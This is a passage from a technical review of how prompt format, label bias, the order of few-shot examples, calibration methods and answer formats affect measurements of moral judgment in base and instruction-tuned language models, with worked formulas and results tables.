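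These gains were possible because the scores already separated the categories. With one film-review prompt, the model labeled too many reviews positive when the threshold for "Positive" was 0.50, but raising the threshold to 0.68 brought its accuracy to 94%.

Later models benefited less. Tan and colleagues applied the method to eight classification tests with three solved examples. On average, it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and raised Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.8.

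### Whether "N/A" is neutral

Contextual calibration assumes that "N/A" favors neither answer. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, tested this on reviews with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model. After calibration with "N/A", the model leaned slightly toward "positive", and more so with a longer string of "N/A"s. The same number of random English words had no such effect. The model apparently associated "N/A" with negative reviews, so dividing by the answer probabilities it gave for "N/A" overcorrected.

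The choice of calibration input also affected accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' results. GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% after calibration with "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man".

Neither team tested moral judgments, where "N/A" could be a particularly poor choice. A form that lists a person's action as "N/A" may mean that the person did nothing, and doing nothing is usually not wrong. A model with no label bias might therefore still answer "No". If it gave "No" a probability of 0.70, calibration would turn a real verdict of 0.60 for "not wrong" into 0.61 for "wrong".

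A researcher can check for this by replacing "Wrong?" with "Okay?" throughout the prompt and changing the answers in the examples to match. A model that favors the word "No" will still favor it after "N/A", while one that treats "N/A" as a harmless action will switch to "Yes".

### Calibrating with words from the test

Random words can also carry moral content. Fei and colleagues gave GPT-J random words from a set of tweets labeled as hateful or neutral. The model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the set contained nearly equal numbers of hateful and neutral tweets. Random English words produced no preference, so the vocabulary of the tweets had pushed the model toward "hate", whatever the tweets meant. A moral test full of words like "stole" and "lied" could push a model toward "wrong" in the same way.

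Their remedy, domain-context calibration, divides by probabilities measured on such random words:

score(y) = P(y | x, C) / P̄(y | C)

Here x is the text to classify, y is a possible answer and C stands for the solved examples. P̄ is the average probability of y over 20 strings of random words from the test, each as long as an average test item. Suppose the model gives "wrong" an average probability of 0.80 after the random words and a probability of 0.70 after a scenario about a borrowed bicycle. The ratios are 0.70/0.80 = 0.88 for "wrong" and 0.30/0.20 = 1.50 for "fine", so the corrected verdict is "fine".

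The next table gives results on three sets of tweets that people had labeled for hate, irony or offensiveness. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, which weights every category equally and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

| Base model | Solved examples | Uncorrected | "N/A"-style calibration | Random words from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
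| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Using "N/A" seriously hurt results on judging whether tweets are hateful or offensive when the prompt had no examples, and this task is closer to moral judgment than classifying news is. But the remedy also treats the vocabulary's influence as an error. If most scenarios that mention stealing do describe wrongs, the remedy removes some useful evidence.

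When Fei and colleagues replaced "hate" and "neutral" with less loaded answer words, either "X" and "Y" or "favor" and "against", the tweets' vocabulary no longer biased GPT-J. After calibration, however, the original words gave the best results.

Tan and colleagues' Surprise Calibration addresses bias that varies between questions because each prompt uses different solved examples. It measures the surprise of each example's label as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. A label of "wrong" has a surprise of 2.30 if the model gave it a probability of 0.1, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9. Surprising labels tended to shift the model's later answers more. A small separate network, trained on labeled data, converts the sequence of surprises into a correction for each answer.

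The method raised average accuracy on the eight tests by 4.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, but none of the tests concerned morality. It is less useful for a moral test that uses the same examples throughout, because a single correction may be enough.

### "Yes" and "no" in base models

A simpler correction uses the model's average scores on real questions. If half the correct answers are "Yes" and half are "No", an unbiased model should give the two words about the same log-probability on average. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) estimated these averages from 100 questions with balanced answers and subtracted them from the scores on the remaining questions. They tested six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, using prompts with two solved examples. On yes/no questions, the models generally leaned toward "No", and the base versions were usually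 more biased than the tuned ones.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

| Questions | Version | Uncorrected | "N/A"-style calibration | Average scores subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, yes/no | Base | 59.0 | 70.8 | 87.9 |
| Reading comprehension, yes/no | Instruction-tuned | 86.6 | 89.4 | 88.7 |
| Everyday situations, yes/no | Base | 65.9 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
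| Everyday situations, yes/no | Instruction-tuned | 75.0 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU social science, four letters | Base | 69.7 | 55.7 | 69.4 |
| MMLU social science, four letters | Instruction-tuned | 72.6 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Instruction tuning appeared to add almost 28 points on the reading questions before correction, but the difference was less than one point after correction. The base model had given the same answer to about 91% of these questions. A model that does this on a test with balanced answers can score at most about 59%, and the base model scored 59.0%. Its scores distinguished well between questions with different correct answers, but its threshold for choosing an answer was in the wrong place. The same could happen on a moral test, where a researcher might mistake the apparent gain for moral knowledge acquired during tuning.

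Calibration with "N/A" improved the base model's scores on all the yes/no tests but lowered them by 9.5 to 14 points on the tests with four lettered answers, where it added a bias larger than the original. Researchers therefore can't assume that a correction will help unless they have checked it on the same kind of question.

Corrections also rarely transfer between prompt formats, models or datasets. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction estimated for one prompt format to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. The rate was also about 10% between models, and about 22% between datasets. Estimating a new correction for a moral test requires some human labels, because the sample has to be balanced. With two possible answers, those labels set only a single threshold, so they can't teach the model which actions are wrong.

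The direction of the bias can change with the type of question. In an earlier experiment, for *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), the same two researchers tested eight base models from four families, along with their tuned versions. Without solved examples, every family leaned toward "Yes" on questions such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" Three of the four leaned toward "No" when the question depended on a preceding sentence, such as one about Chao making Yan's job easier. Correcting the bias with an almost empty input overshot in three of four conditions, and in one of those it left an average bias about as large as before but in the opposite direction.

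### Moral questions asked in opposite ways

Models show similar biases on moral dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models about the same dilemmas with questions worded in opposite ways. Most of the models leaned toward "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The wording affected them far more than it affected people. After comparing models with and without fine-tuning, Cheung and colleagues concluded that the bias probably comes from the fine-tuning that turns models into chatbots. By contrast, Bhatt and Ivanova found that tuned models were less biased than base models on factual questions.

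Results from other studies of language models differ on how general the preference for "no" is. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found it in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Lu, Zhang and Wang's *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models judged value statements more negatively with two options than on a continuous scale. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested recent instruction-tuned and reasoning models and found that some leaned strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no".

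The most detailed study of this bias in moral judgment is *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026). Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with various reasoning settings, 23 configurations in all. Each was given many versions of 20 established dilemmas, on matters such as assisted dying and sacrificing someone for the greater good, for a total of 1.35 million answers at a temperature of 1. The study shows how to separate such a bias into components, but its figures are not evidence about base models because all ten models are instruction-tuned assistants.

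The basic comparison is between two questions that differ in one word, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the action when support means saying "yes", and p₋ the probability that it supports the action when support means saying "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
b = p₊ − p₋

where z is the model's stance, from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for complete support, and b is the bias toward "yes". Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 50% of the time. Then z is 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4 and b is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A model that supported the action 70% of the time under both questions would have the same stance, but its bias would be zero. A researcher who asked only the first question would wrongly conclude that the biased model supports the action more.

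### Word, position and verdict

With the instruction "Answer only with yes or no", b could reflect a bias toward the word "yes", the option listed first, or an affirmative verdict. Huang therefore repeated the questions with "no" listed first. Half the sum of the two values of b is the effect of the word, and half their difference is the effect of its position.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b was −0.91 when "yes" came first, and the reported components imply that it was −0.49 when "no" came first. The word effect is (−0.91 − 0.49)/2 = −0.70, a strong bias toward "no". The position effect is (−0.91 + 0.49)/2 = −0.21, a weaker bias toward whichever word comes last.

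The word effect could still come from the word itself or from the verdict it expresses. To separate them, Huang told the models to answer with a letter, such as A for yes and B for no, and varied the letters' meanings and order. Any remaining preference for the affirmative answer is a verdict effect. The table compares three models run without reasoning.

| Model | b with "yes" first | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict effect with letters |
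|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The two Claude models favored only the word "no" and the last position, with almost no preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna looked unbiased when it answered with "yes" and "no" but strongly favored affirmative verdicts when it answered with letters or other pairs of labels. Every configuration had at least one clear bias, and newer or larger models were not consistently less biased.

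The verdict effect in GPT-5.6-Luna depends partly on how the questions are worded. The comparison relies on "approve" and "oppose" being exact opposites, but a model might not treat them that way. When Huang instead rewrote the whole question, so that "yes" supported one action in one version and the alternative in the other, the effect shrank from 0.42 to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.42 figure therefore shouldn't be read as a general tendency to say yes to moral proposals.

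Reasoning reduced some of the biases. Turning it on moved b 0.70 closer to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most extensive reasoning nearly eliminated the position effect but left the word effect in place. For GPT-5.6-Luna, b hardly changed, but the verdict effect fell from 0.42 to 0.22. A test with only "yes" and "no" would not have shown this improvement.

### Close calls and clear cases

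The bias was largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here θ is the model's stance, measured by separate ratings, m is how strongly the form of the question affects its answers, and s is how gradually its answers change from one side to the other. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. If m and s are both 0.2, an undecided model with θ = 0 has probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so b is 0.46. With θ = 0.8, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, so b is only 0.04.

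A low b can therefore reflect dilemmas that were easy for the model rather than robustness. Moral test sets often contain only scenarios that people agree on, such as those in ETHICS. If these scenarios are also easy for a model, it may show little bias on them but much more on contested questions.

### Graded ratings and free text

θ is calculated from numerical ratings rather than "yes" or "no" answers. Models separately rated how acceptable an action and its alternative were, on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Huang also varied the wording and which end of the scale meant "acceptable", giving 24 forms per dilemma. After conversion to a common scale from 0 to 1, θ is the average rating of the action minus that of the alternative. The typical spread of θ between equivalent forms was 0.10 to 0.21, compared with a bias of up to 0.91 for "yes" and "no". Most of that spread came from the form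 of the question and less than a tenth from repeated sampling, so drawing more samples of one form would have helped little.

In a further test, the models stated in their own words what they would do, and two other language models classified the decisions. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 answers, and they never disagreed about which side those decisions took. The resulting stances correlated with the graded ratings at a median of 0.87 across configurations, and agreed equally well with z, the stance from paired yes/no questions. Three quite different procedures ranked the dilemmas in much the same order by how strongly a model favored the action.

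The main comparisons use only 18 dilemmas, excluding two about a veterinarian that some models refused to answer. The models may have seen many of the stories in training. The free-text test relied on assistants that almost always decide when asked, and a base model may not. Paired questions are easier to adapt to base models, because a researcher can read p₊ and p₋ directly from the model's renormalized probabilities for "yes" and "no".

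## Effects of few-shot examples and question layout

Solved examples cause some of the label biases described above, but researchers use them because a base model may not answer without them. The examples can also supply moral content, and rearranging them can change a score by tens of points.

### What solved examples add

Suppose a prompt labels returning a lost wallet "not wrong" and reading a roommate's diary "wrong". These two examples show a base model that the task is to judge actions, and they show the answer format and the label words. They also supply a little moral content, that people condemn reading someone else's diary. A researcher who wants to measure what the model learned in pretraining needs the examples to convey the task, format and label words, but not the moral content.

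Changing the labels can help to separate these effects. A researcher can shuffle them, so that each action gets "wrong" or "not wrong" at random, or reverse them, so that returning the wallet becomes "wrong". The actions, format and label words stay the same. For a model that can already tell right from wrong, the expected scores are:

| Labels in the examples | If the model uses only the task and format | If the model also follows the labels |
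|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Shuffled | High | Closer to 50% |
| Reversed | High | Below 50% |

Suppose a model scores 60% without examples, 80% with correctly labeled examples and 77% with examples whose labels are shuffled. Then 17 of the 20 points gained don't depend on the labels being correct, and at most a small part of the gain comes from moral content.

When the labels in the few-shot examples are reversed, a model that scores 20% against the original labels separates the two kinds of action as well as one that scores 80%, but gives them the opposite labels. It has learned from the examples which label goes with which kind of action, but it probably didn't learn the moral distinction from them, because a handful of examples can't cover the variety of actions in a test.

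The moral content of an example matters more when the example resembles the question. If the prompt labels feeding spoiled fish to a neighbor's cat "wrong", a model can judge the story about the dog and the expired meat by copying that label. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) searched the dataset's training set for examples similar to each question and put them in the prompt. This significantly improved the scores of GPT-4, an instruction-tuned model. The examples may have shown it more precisely how the annotators judged such cases, or it may have copied the examples' labels. Either way, the higher scores reflect help that a fixed set of unrelated examples would not give.

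### GPT-3 and recent assistants on ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues published the first few-shot scores on ETHICS in 2020, for GPT-3. The table compares them with the scores of ALBERT-xxlarge, a much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on thousands of ETHICS examples. The hard questions are those on which two other small fine-tuned models did worst. All figures are percentages.

| Part of ETHICS | Guessing | GPT-3, normal | GPT-3, hard | ALBERT, normal | ALBERT, hard |
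|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 | 15.2 | 11.9 | 59.9 | 38.2 |
| Deontology | 6.3 | 15.9 | 9.5 | 64.1 | 37.2 |
| Virtue ethics | 8.2 | 18.2 | 9.5 | 64.1 | 37.8 |
| Utilitarianism | 50.0 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Commonsense morality | 50.0 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 85.1 | 59.0 |

GPT-3 did worse than the fine-tuned model on every part except the hard commonsense questions. It may have had an advantage on those questions, which were chosen because small fine-tuned models got them wrong.

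The scores on justice and deontology are low partly because related answers are scored in groups of four, and a group counts as correct only if all four answers are correct. If GPT-3's answers within a group were independent, its 15.2% on justice would correspond to 0.152^(1/4), or about 62% per answer. That is still well below its 73.3% on commonsense morality, but the difference is much smaller than in the table.

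The prompts also differed between parts. Long commonsense scenarios followed eight short solved examples instead of the usual 32, so that the text would fit. For utilitarianism, which asks which of two experiences is more pleasant, GPT-3 rated each experience separately from 1 to 10. In the examples, the researchers rated a walk in the park 7 and a fall down the stairs 2, and they called these ratings somewhat arbitrary. GPT-3 still ordered 73.7% of the normal pairs correctly, so the examples did not need exact labels to be useful.

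Solved examples make much less difference to recent assistants. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of prompting four instruction-tuned models for moral judgments. The next table shows the models' percentage accuracy on short ETHICS scenarios, with a direct instruction alone and with five solved examples added.

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
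| GPT-4.1 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.7 | 91.9 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 gained more than one percentage point. With roughly 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 94%, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the changes in the other three models could easily be sampling error. Those models also had little room to improve.

In a further test, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 five examples that all had the same label. Its accuracy fell by only about one point, whether the examples were all acceptable or all unacceptable actions. Its answers also did not shift toward the examples' label. After five unacceptable actions, it correctly classified 98.2% of the unacceptable actions in the test, compared with 98.1% after a mixed set.

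The small effects in *ProMoral-Bench* are weak evidence about base models, which could react quite differently. GPT-4.1 was given an instruction, while a base model may have to infer the task from the examples. GPT-3's recency bias on film reviews, for instance, was much larger than any effect in that benchmark.

### The order of the examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, prompted base models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families with the same four solved examples in all 24 possible orders. On film reviews, some orders gave an accuracy above 85% and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

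They then repeated the experiment with different sets of examples on eleven classification tasks, none of them about morality. The table shows the average accuracy on two of the tasks, followed by the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Base model | Positive or negative film review | Subjective or objective sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 58.9 ± 7.8 | 52.1 ± 0.7 |
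| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 66.8 ± 10.8 | 59.7 ± 10.4 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 49.1 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 71.2 ± 7.3 |

The largest model was very stable on film reviews but not on the other task. A small deviation can also mean that a model is close to guessing whatever the order of the examples, as with the smallest GPT-2 on subjective sentences. Adding examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

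An order of examples that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. Across all 24 orders, the rankings for the two GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. Using the same order for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since that order may suit one model better than the others.

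Most of the bad example orders made a model give nearly every question the same label. Contextual calibration raised average accuracy considerably, which is consistent with label bias being the main problem, but results still varied a lot between orders.

Lu and colleagues also found a way to choose an order without labeled data. The model first writes new questions in the style of the examples. The researcher then has it label these questions under each order, and prefers orders that produce a balanced mix of labels. The measure of balance is the entropy

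H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of questions that get label v. An even split between two labels gives 0.69, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33. Choosing orders this way raised the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8% on film reviews and cut the standard deviation from 10.8 to 3.9 points. The method assumes that a good prompt produces balanced answers. On a moral test where most of the actions are wrong, it could favor an order that makes the model too lenient.

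*Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of reordering few-shot examples with the effect of choosing different ones. It concludes that order has a significant effect and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

### Spacing, separators and capital letters

Changes that no reader would consider meaningful can also alter a score. These two layouts ask for the same judgment:

> Action: I read my roommate's diary. Judgment:
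>
> ACTION - I read my roommate's diary. || JUDGMENT -

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how prompt layout affects accuracy on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied separators, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options, but kept the wording, the solved examples and their order fixed. For each task, they drew ten layouts at random and recorded the spread between the best and worst accuracy. The models included Llama 2 in three sizes, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5.

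The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. For the Llama 2 models, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every setting, and the largest spread was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the problem.

The spread between the best and worst layouts widens as a researcher tries more of them, so it is not a margin of error. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of ten layouts is about three standard deviations. A spread of 7.5 points then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4, so a typical task is much more stable than the extreme cases suggest.

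Layout can still change which model appears better. When either the 13- or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a second layout 14% of the time. Both differences were statistically significant in about three quarters of these reversals. A large test set would not have prevented the reversals, because the uncertainty came from the layout, not the number of questions.

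These figures come from ranking the valid answers by probability. The spreads were even larger when Sclar and colleagues had the models generate text and checked whether it began with the correct answer. Generated answers can also fail because an unusual layout may lead a model to write something that isn't a valid answer.

### Answering in words or with a letter

A researcher can put a multiple-choice question to a base model in two ways. To test it with letters, the prompt lists the options and the model completes "Answer:" with A, B, C or D:

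> Keeping a lost wallet is
> A. generous
> B. dishonest
> Answer:

A researcher can test a moral judgment by ending the prompt after "Keeping a lost wallet is" and comparing the probabilities of "generous" and "dishonest". The prompt doesn't list the options, and completing the sentence is close to what a base model does in pretraining. In a multiple-choice layout, the model must also match the best option to its letter, which a weaker model may be unable to do even when it can complete the sentence correctly.

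*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing language models, compared the letter and word formats on 15 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the eight weakest models scored close to chance with letters but above chance with words. The strongest models scored higher with letters. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with words.

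The ability to answer with letters appears during pretraining. The researchers tested the base model OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU at successive points in training. At first it scored above chance only with words. Its score with letters began to rise after about 400 billion tokens, and by late in training it was well above the score with words, which had leveled off. Tested only with letters, the model would have seemed to acquire its knowledge suddenly at about 400 billion tokens, but it already had some, since it was scoring above chance with words before then.

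The same ambiguity affects published results. Llama 3 8B scored 78.6% on ARC-Challenge in Meta's documentation and 60.2% on a public leaderboard. Both evaluations used the same test name and put 25 solved examples in the prompt, but Meta scored the letters of the answer choices, while the leaderboard scored their wording.

Stronger models don't always do better with letters. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, including base models. The table gives their average accuracy, in percent, when the prompt contains no solved examples.

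| Test | What it asks for | Letters | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answers to exam questions | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| PIQA | A sensible way to do a physical task | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible continuation | 34.4 | 70.8 |

The models did better with words when the answer naturally continued the text, and better with letters when the question required a comparison. Giving them up to ten solved examples narrowed the gap between the two formats but often didn't close it.

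This pattern suggests that words suit a verdict such as "Keeping a lost wallet is dishonest" and letters suit a question about which of four actions is worst. But this is a guess, and Lee and colleagues found that such guesses can be poor. They wrote rules that assign each question to a format based on its grammar, then trained a classifier to apply them. On MMLU, all 22 models were less accurate with the classifier's choices than when each used its better format for every question, by an average of 7.9 points.

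*OLMES* requires testing each model in both formats and reporting the better score, using five fixed examples with a balanced mix of answers. The developers of OLMo 2, a later family of base models, followed this rule in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The rule keeps a weak model from failing only because it can't use letters, but it also slightly inflates scores by chance. On a moral test with 500 questions and two equally common answers, a model that guesses in both formats would get a better score of about 51.3% on average, assuming that its errors in the two formats are independent. That bias is small compared with the differences in the table, but it matters when a score is close to chance.

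### Two moral scenarios in one question

The MMLU task Moral Scenarios adds another step because each letter stands for a pair of verdicts on two scenarios. A model also can't judge how plausible an option such as "Wrong, Not wrong" is without the scenarios.

In 2023, a researcher split each of these questions into two yes/no questions, one per scenario, and reported that accuracy was 37% better. Some of that gain is arithmetic, because a model must get both verdicts right to earn credit for an original question. Guessing therefore scores 25% on the original questions and 50% on the new ones. More generally, if a model judges each scenario correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets both right with probability p². The table shows the gain from splitting the questions when the original format causes no difficulty.

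| Accuracy per scenario | Expected accuracy on pairs | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25 | 100% |
| 70% | 49% | 21 | 43% |
| 73% | 53% | 20 | 37% |
| 90% | 81% | 9 | 11% |

A relative gain of 37% therefore needs no special explanation, because a rise from 53% to 73% would produce it. But if the gain were 37 percentage points, at least 12 of those points would have to come from something else, such as trouble with the format or errors that are not independent, because p − p² is never more than 0.25. We can't use the headline figure to settle the question unless we know which kind of gain it is.

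Correcting for guessing doesn't make scores on single scenarios and pairs fully comparable. A common correction divides a model's improvement over guessing by the largest improvement possible. For a model that judges 70% of scenarios correctly, this gives (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40 on single scenarios and (0.49 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.32 on pairs, where both judgments must be correct. The model looks worse on pairs even though its judgments are equally good.

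The rankings of the models are better evidence that the format causes difficulty. If pairing only squared each model's accuracy, the models would stay in the same order. But among models with 13 billion parameters, accuracy on pairs was slightly negatively correlated with accuracy on single scenarios. One of them, Firefly-Ziya-13B, scored below chance on pairs but narrowly beat the model with the best pair score on single scenarios. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did poorly on pairs but slightly outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo on single scenarios.

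The same researcher then tested whether the two scenarios or the lettered combinations caused the drop in accuracy. Both scenarios stayed in one question, but the model answered with a short statement about each instead of a letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well as on single scenarios, and Vicuna-13B recovered 63% of its lost accuracy. The answer format therefore seems to cause most of the difficulty, although part of the recovery would again be arithmetic if each statement earned credit separately. When the models judged each scenario first and then chose a letter, accuracy was slightly lower than with statements alone.

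This follow-up used a small sample and only those two models, both instruction-tuned. A base model could do even worse with the letters. If a researcher scores only the first token, the model also cannot write down the two verdicts before choosing.

Pairing questions also worsens models' answers on topics other than morality. Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, joined biology questions in pairs and gave each combination of answers its own letter, for a total of 16 options. The relative drop in accuracy per question ranged from 11% to 36% across eight instruction-tuned models. Showing four solved pairs first brought no statistically significant improvement for any model.

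*Let's Do a Thought Experiment* reports that five solved examples raised the Moral Scenarios score of Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, from 57.1% to 68.0%. Each question covers two scenarios, so if errors are independent, the model's accuracy per scenario is the square root of its score, which rose from about 76% to 82%.

The most direct comparison for a base model uses GPT-3's published results on ETHICS and on MMLU's Moral Scenarios task, which takes its material from ETHICS. GPT-3 scored 73.3% on the normal commonsense questions in ETHICS and 66.0% on the hard ones. Each Moral Scenarios question requires two judgments, so squaring these figures predicts a score between 44% and 54%. GPT-3 scored 25%, the same as guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the ETHICS prompts had up to 32 solved examples and the MMLU prompts at most five, and the ETHICS questions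 included long stories. Still, a researcher who had seen only the 25% would have concluded that GPT-3 could not predict common moral judgments, when it could predict about 70% of them in another format.

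## How much measured moral knowledge depends on the method

GPT-3's scores on Moral Scenarios suggest that it lacked common moral knowledge, while its scores on ETHICS suggest that it had gained this knowledge in pretraining. Both conclusions depend on assumptions about the method that the scores don't test.

### When a low score shows that knowledge is absent

The argument from a low score has two premises:

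1. The model scored near chance on a moral test.
2. A model with the relevant knowledge would have scored well above chance on the same test.

If a model does badly on a test and a knowledgeable model would have done better, the model probably lacks the knowledge. We can tell from the score whether the first condition holds, but the second depends on the test.

A researcher can support the argument by showing that the model can answer non-moral questions in the same format. Suppose a model labels "This happened outdoors" correctly for 90% of scenarios but "What I did was clearly wrong" for only 50%. The true/false format is then unlikely to be the obstacle. The argument is stronger if the model also fails on moral questions with other wordings and answer formats, because each has different difficulties.

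Without such a check, a low score may be only weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that the knowledge is absent, and a model without it always scores near chance. If the format makes a knowledgeable model score near chance 60% of the time, a low score raises that probability to only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 63%. If the format does so only 5% of the time, the probability rises to 95%.

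In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) base their objection to such arguments on developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months look toward an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call a challenge unrelated to the ability under test a task demand. For example, turning a sum into a word problem adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

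Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability, though none of their tests concerned morality. For number patterns and trick questions, they had models either write an answer (more demanding) or choose between fixed ones. For word prediction and grammar, they either asked the model a question (more demanding) or read its probabilities directly. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A single demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference in knowledge between a larger and a smaller model.

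Choosing an answer isn't always easier than writing one. Hu and Frank mention a study in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the study's wrong options were deliberately difficult.

The objection can also go too far, because a researcher can blame the format for any failure, and one who keeps changing the prompt may eventually get a good score by luck. To show that the format caused a low score, the researcher should name a particular demand it makes, remove that demand, and show that accuracy rises on new questions. Histoires Morales comes close to doing this for the instruction-tuned Mistral, which scored 51% by the likelihood of actions and 94% when it chose between them.

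### When a high score shows that knowledge was already there

The opposite argument needs three premises:

1. After some elicitation procedure, a base model's judgments agree closely with people's.
2. The agreement comes from moral knowledge, and not from memorized test items or a feature that happens to accompany the labels.
3. The procedure didn't supply that knowledge.

If all three hold, the model acquired the knowledge in pretraining. The argument is most convincing when the procedure supplies very little information. For example, if correcting a threshold alone raises accuracy from 50% to 85%, the model must already have distinguished most of the right actions from the wrong ones.

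In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues conclude that their larger training runs on labeled examples probably taught base models something new. They trained the models to check solutions to math problems and to rank answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Increasing the number of correctly labeled examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000 raised accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. Labels the models had generated themselves improved accuracy less, and usually not at all.

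A procedure that uses no human labels can still supply information in other ways, even though it seems ideal for finding out what a base model has already learned. The most thorough attempt on moral questions illustrates this.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced Internal Coherence Maximization in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). The method searches for labels that a base model can predict from one another. Suppose a prompt contains 20 actions labeled "True" or "False". The model can predict any one label from the other 19 if the labels follow a rule it recognizes, but not if they are random.

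The search tries to maximize

U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled items) − I

Here xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its provisional label, I counts the contradictions among the labels, and α is a weight, initially 50. At that weight, one contradiction lowers the score no more than a drop of 0.04 in the sum of log-probabilities. The search therefore also removes contradictions in a separate step. It works as follows:

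1. Pick eight items at random, give them random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another item, which may already have a label. Unlabeled items that are logically related to labeled ones come up more often.
3. Show the model the other labeled items as solved examples, and give the new item whichever label the model finds more probable.
4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of labeling the conflicting items and keep the one with the highest score.
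5. Accept the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a setting that decreases during the search.
6. Return to step 2. In the original tests, the search needed two to four rounds per item on average.

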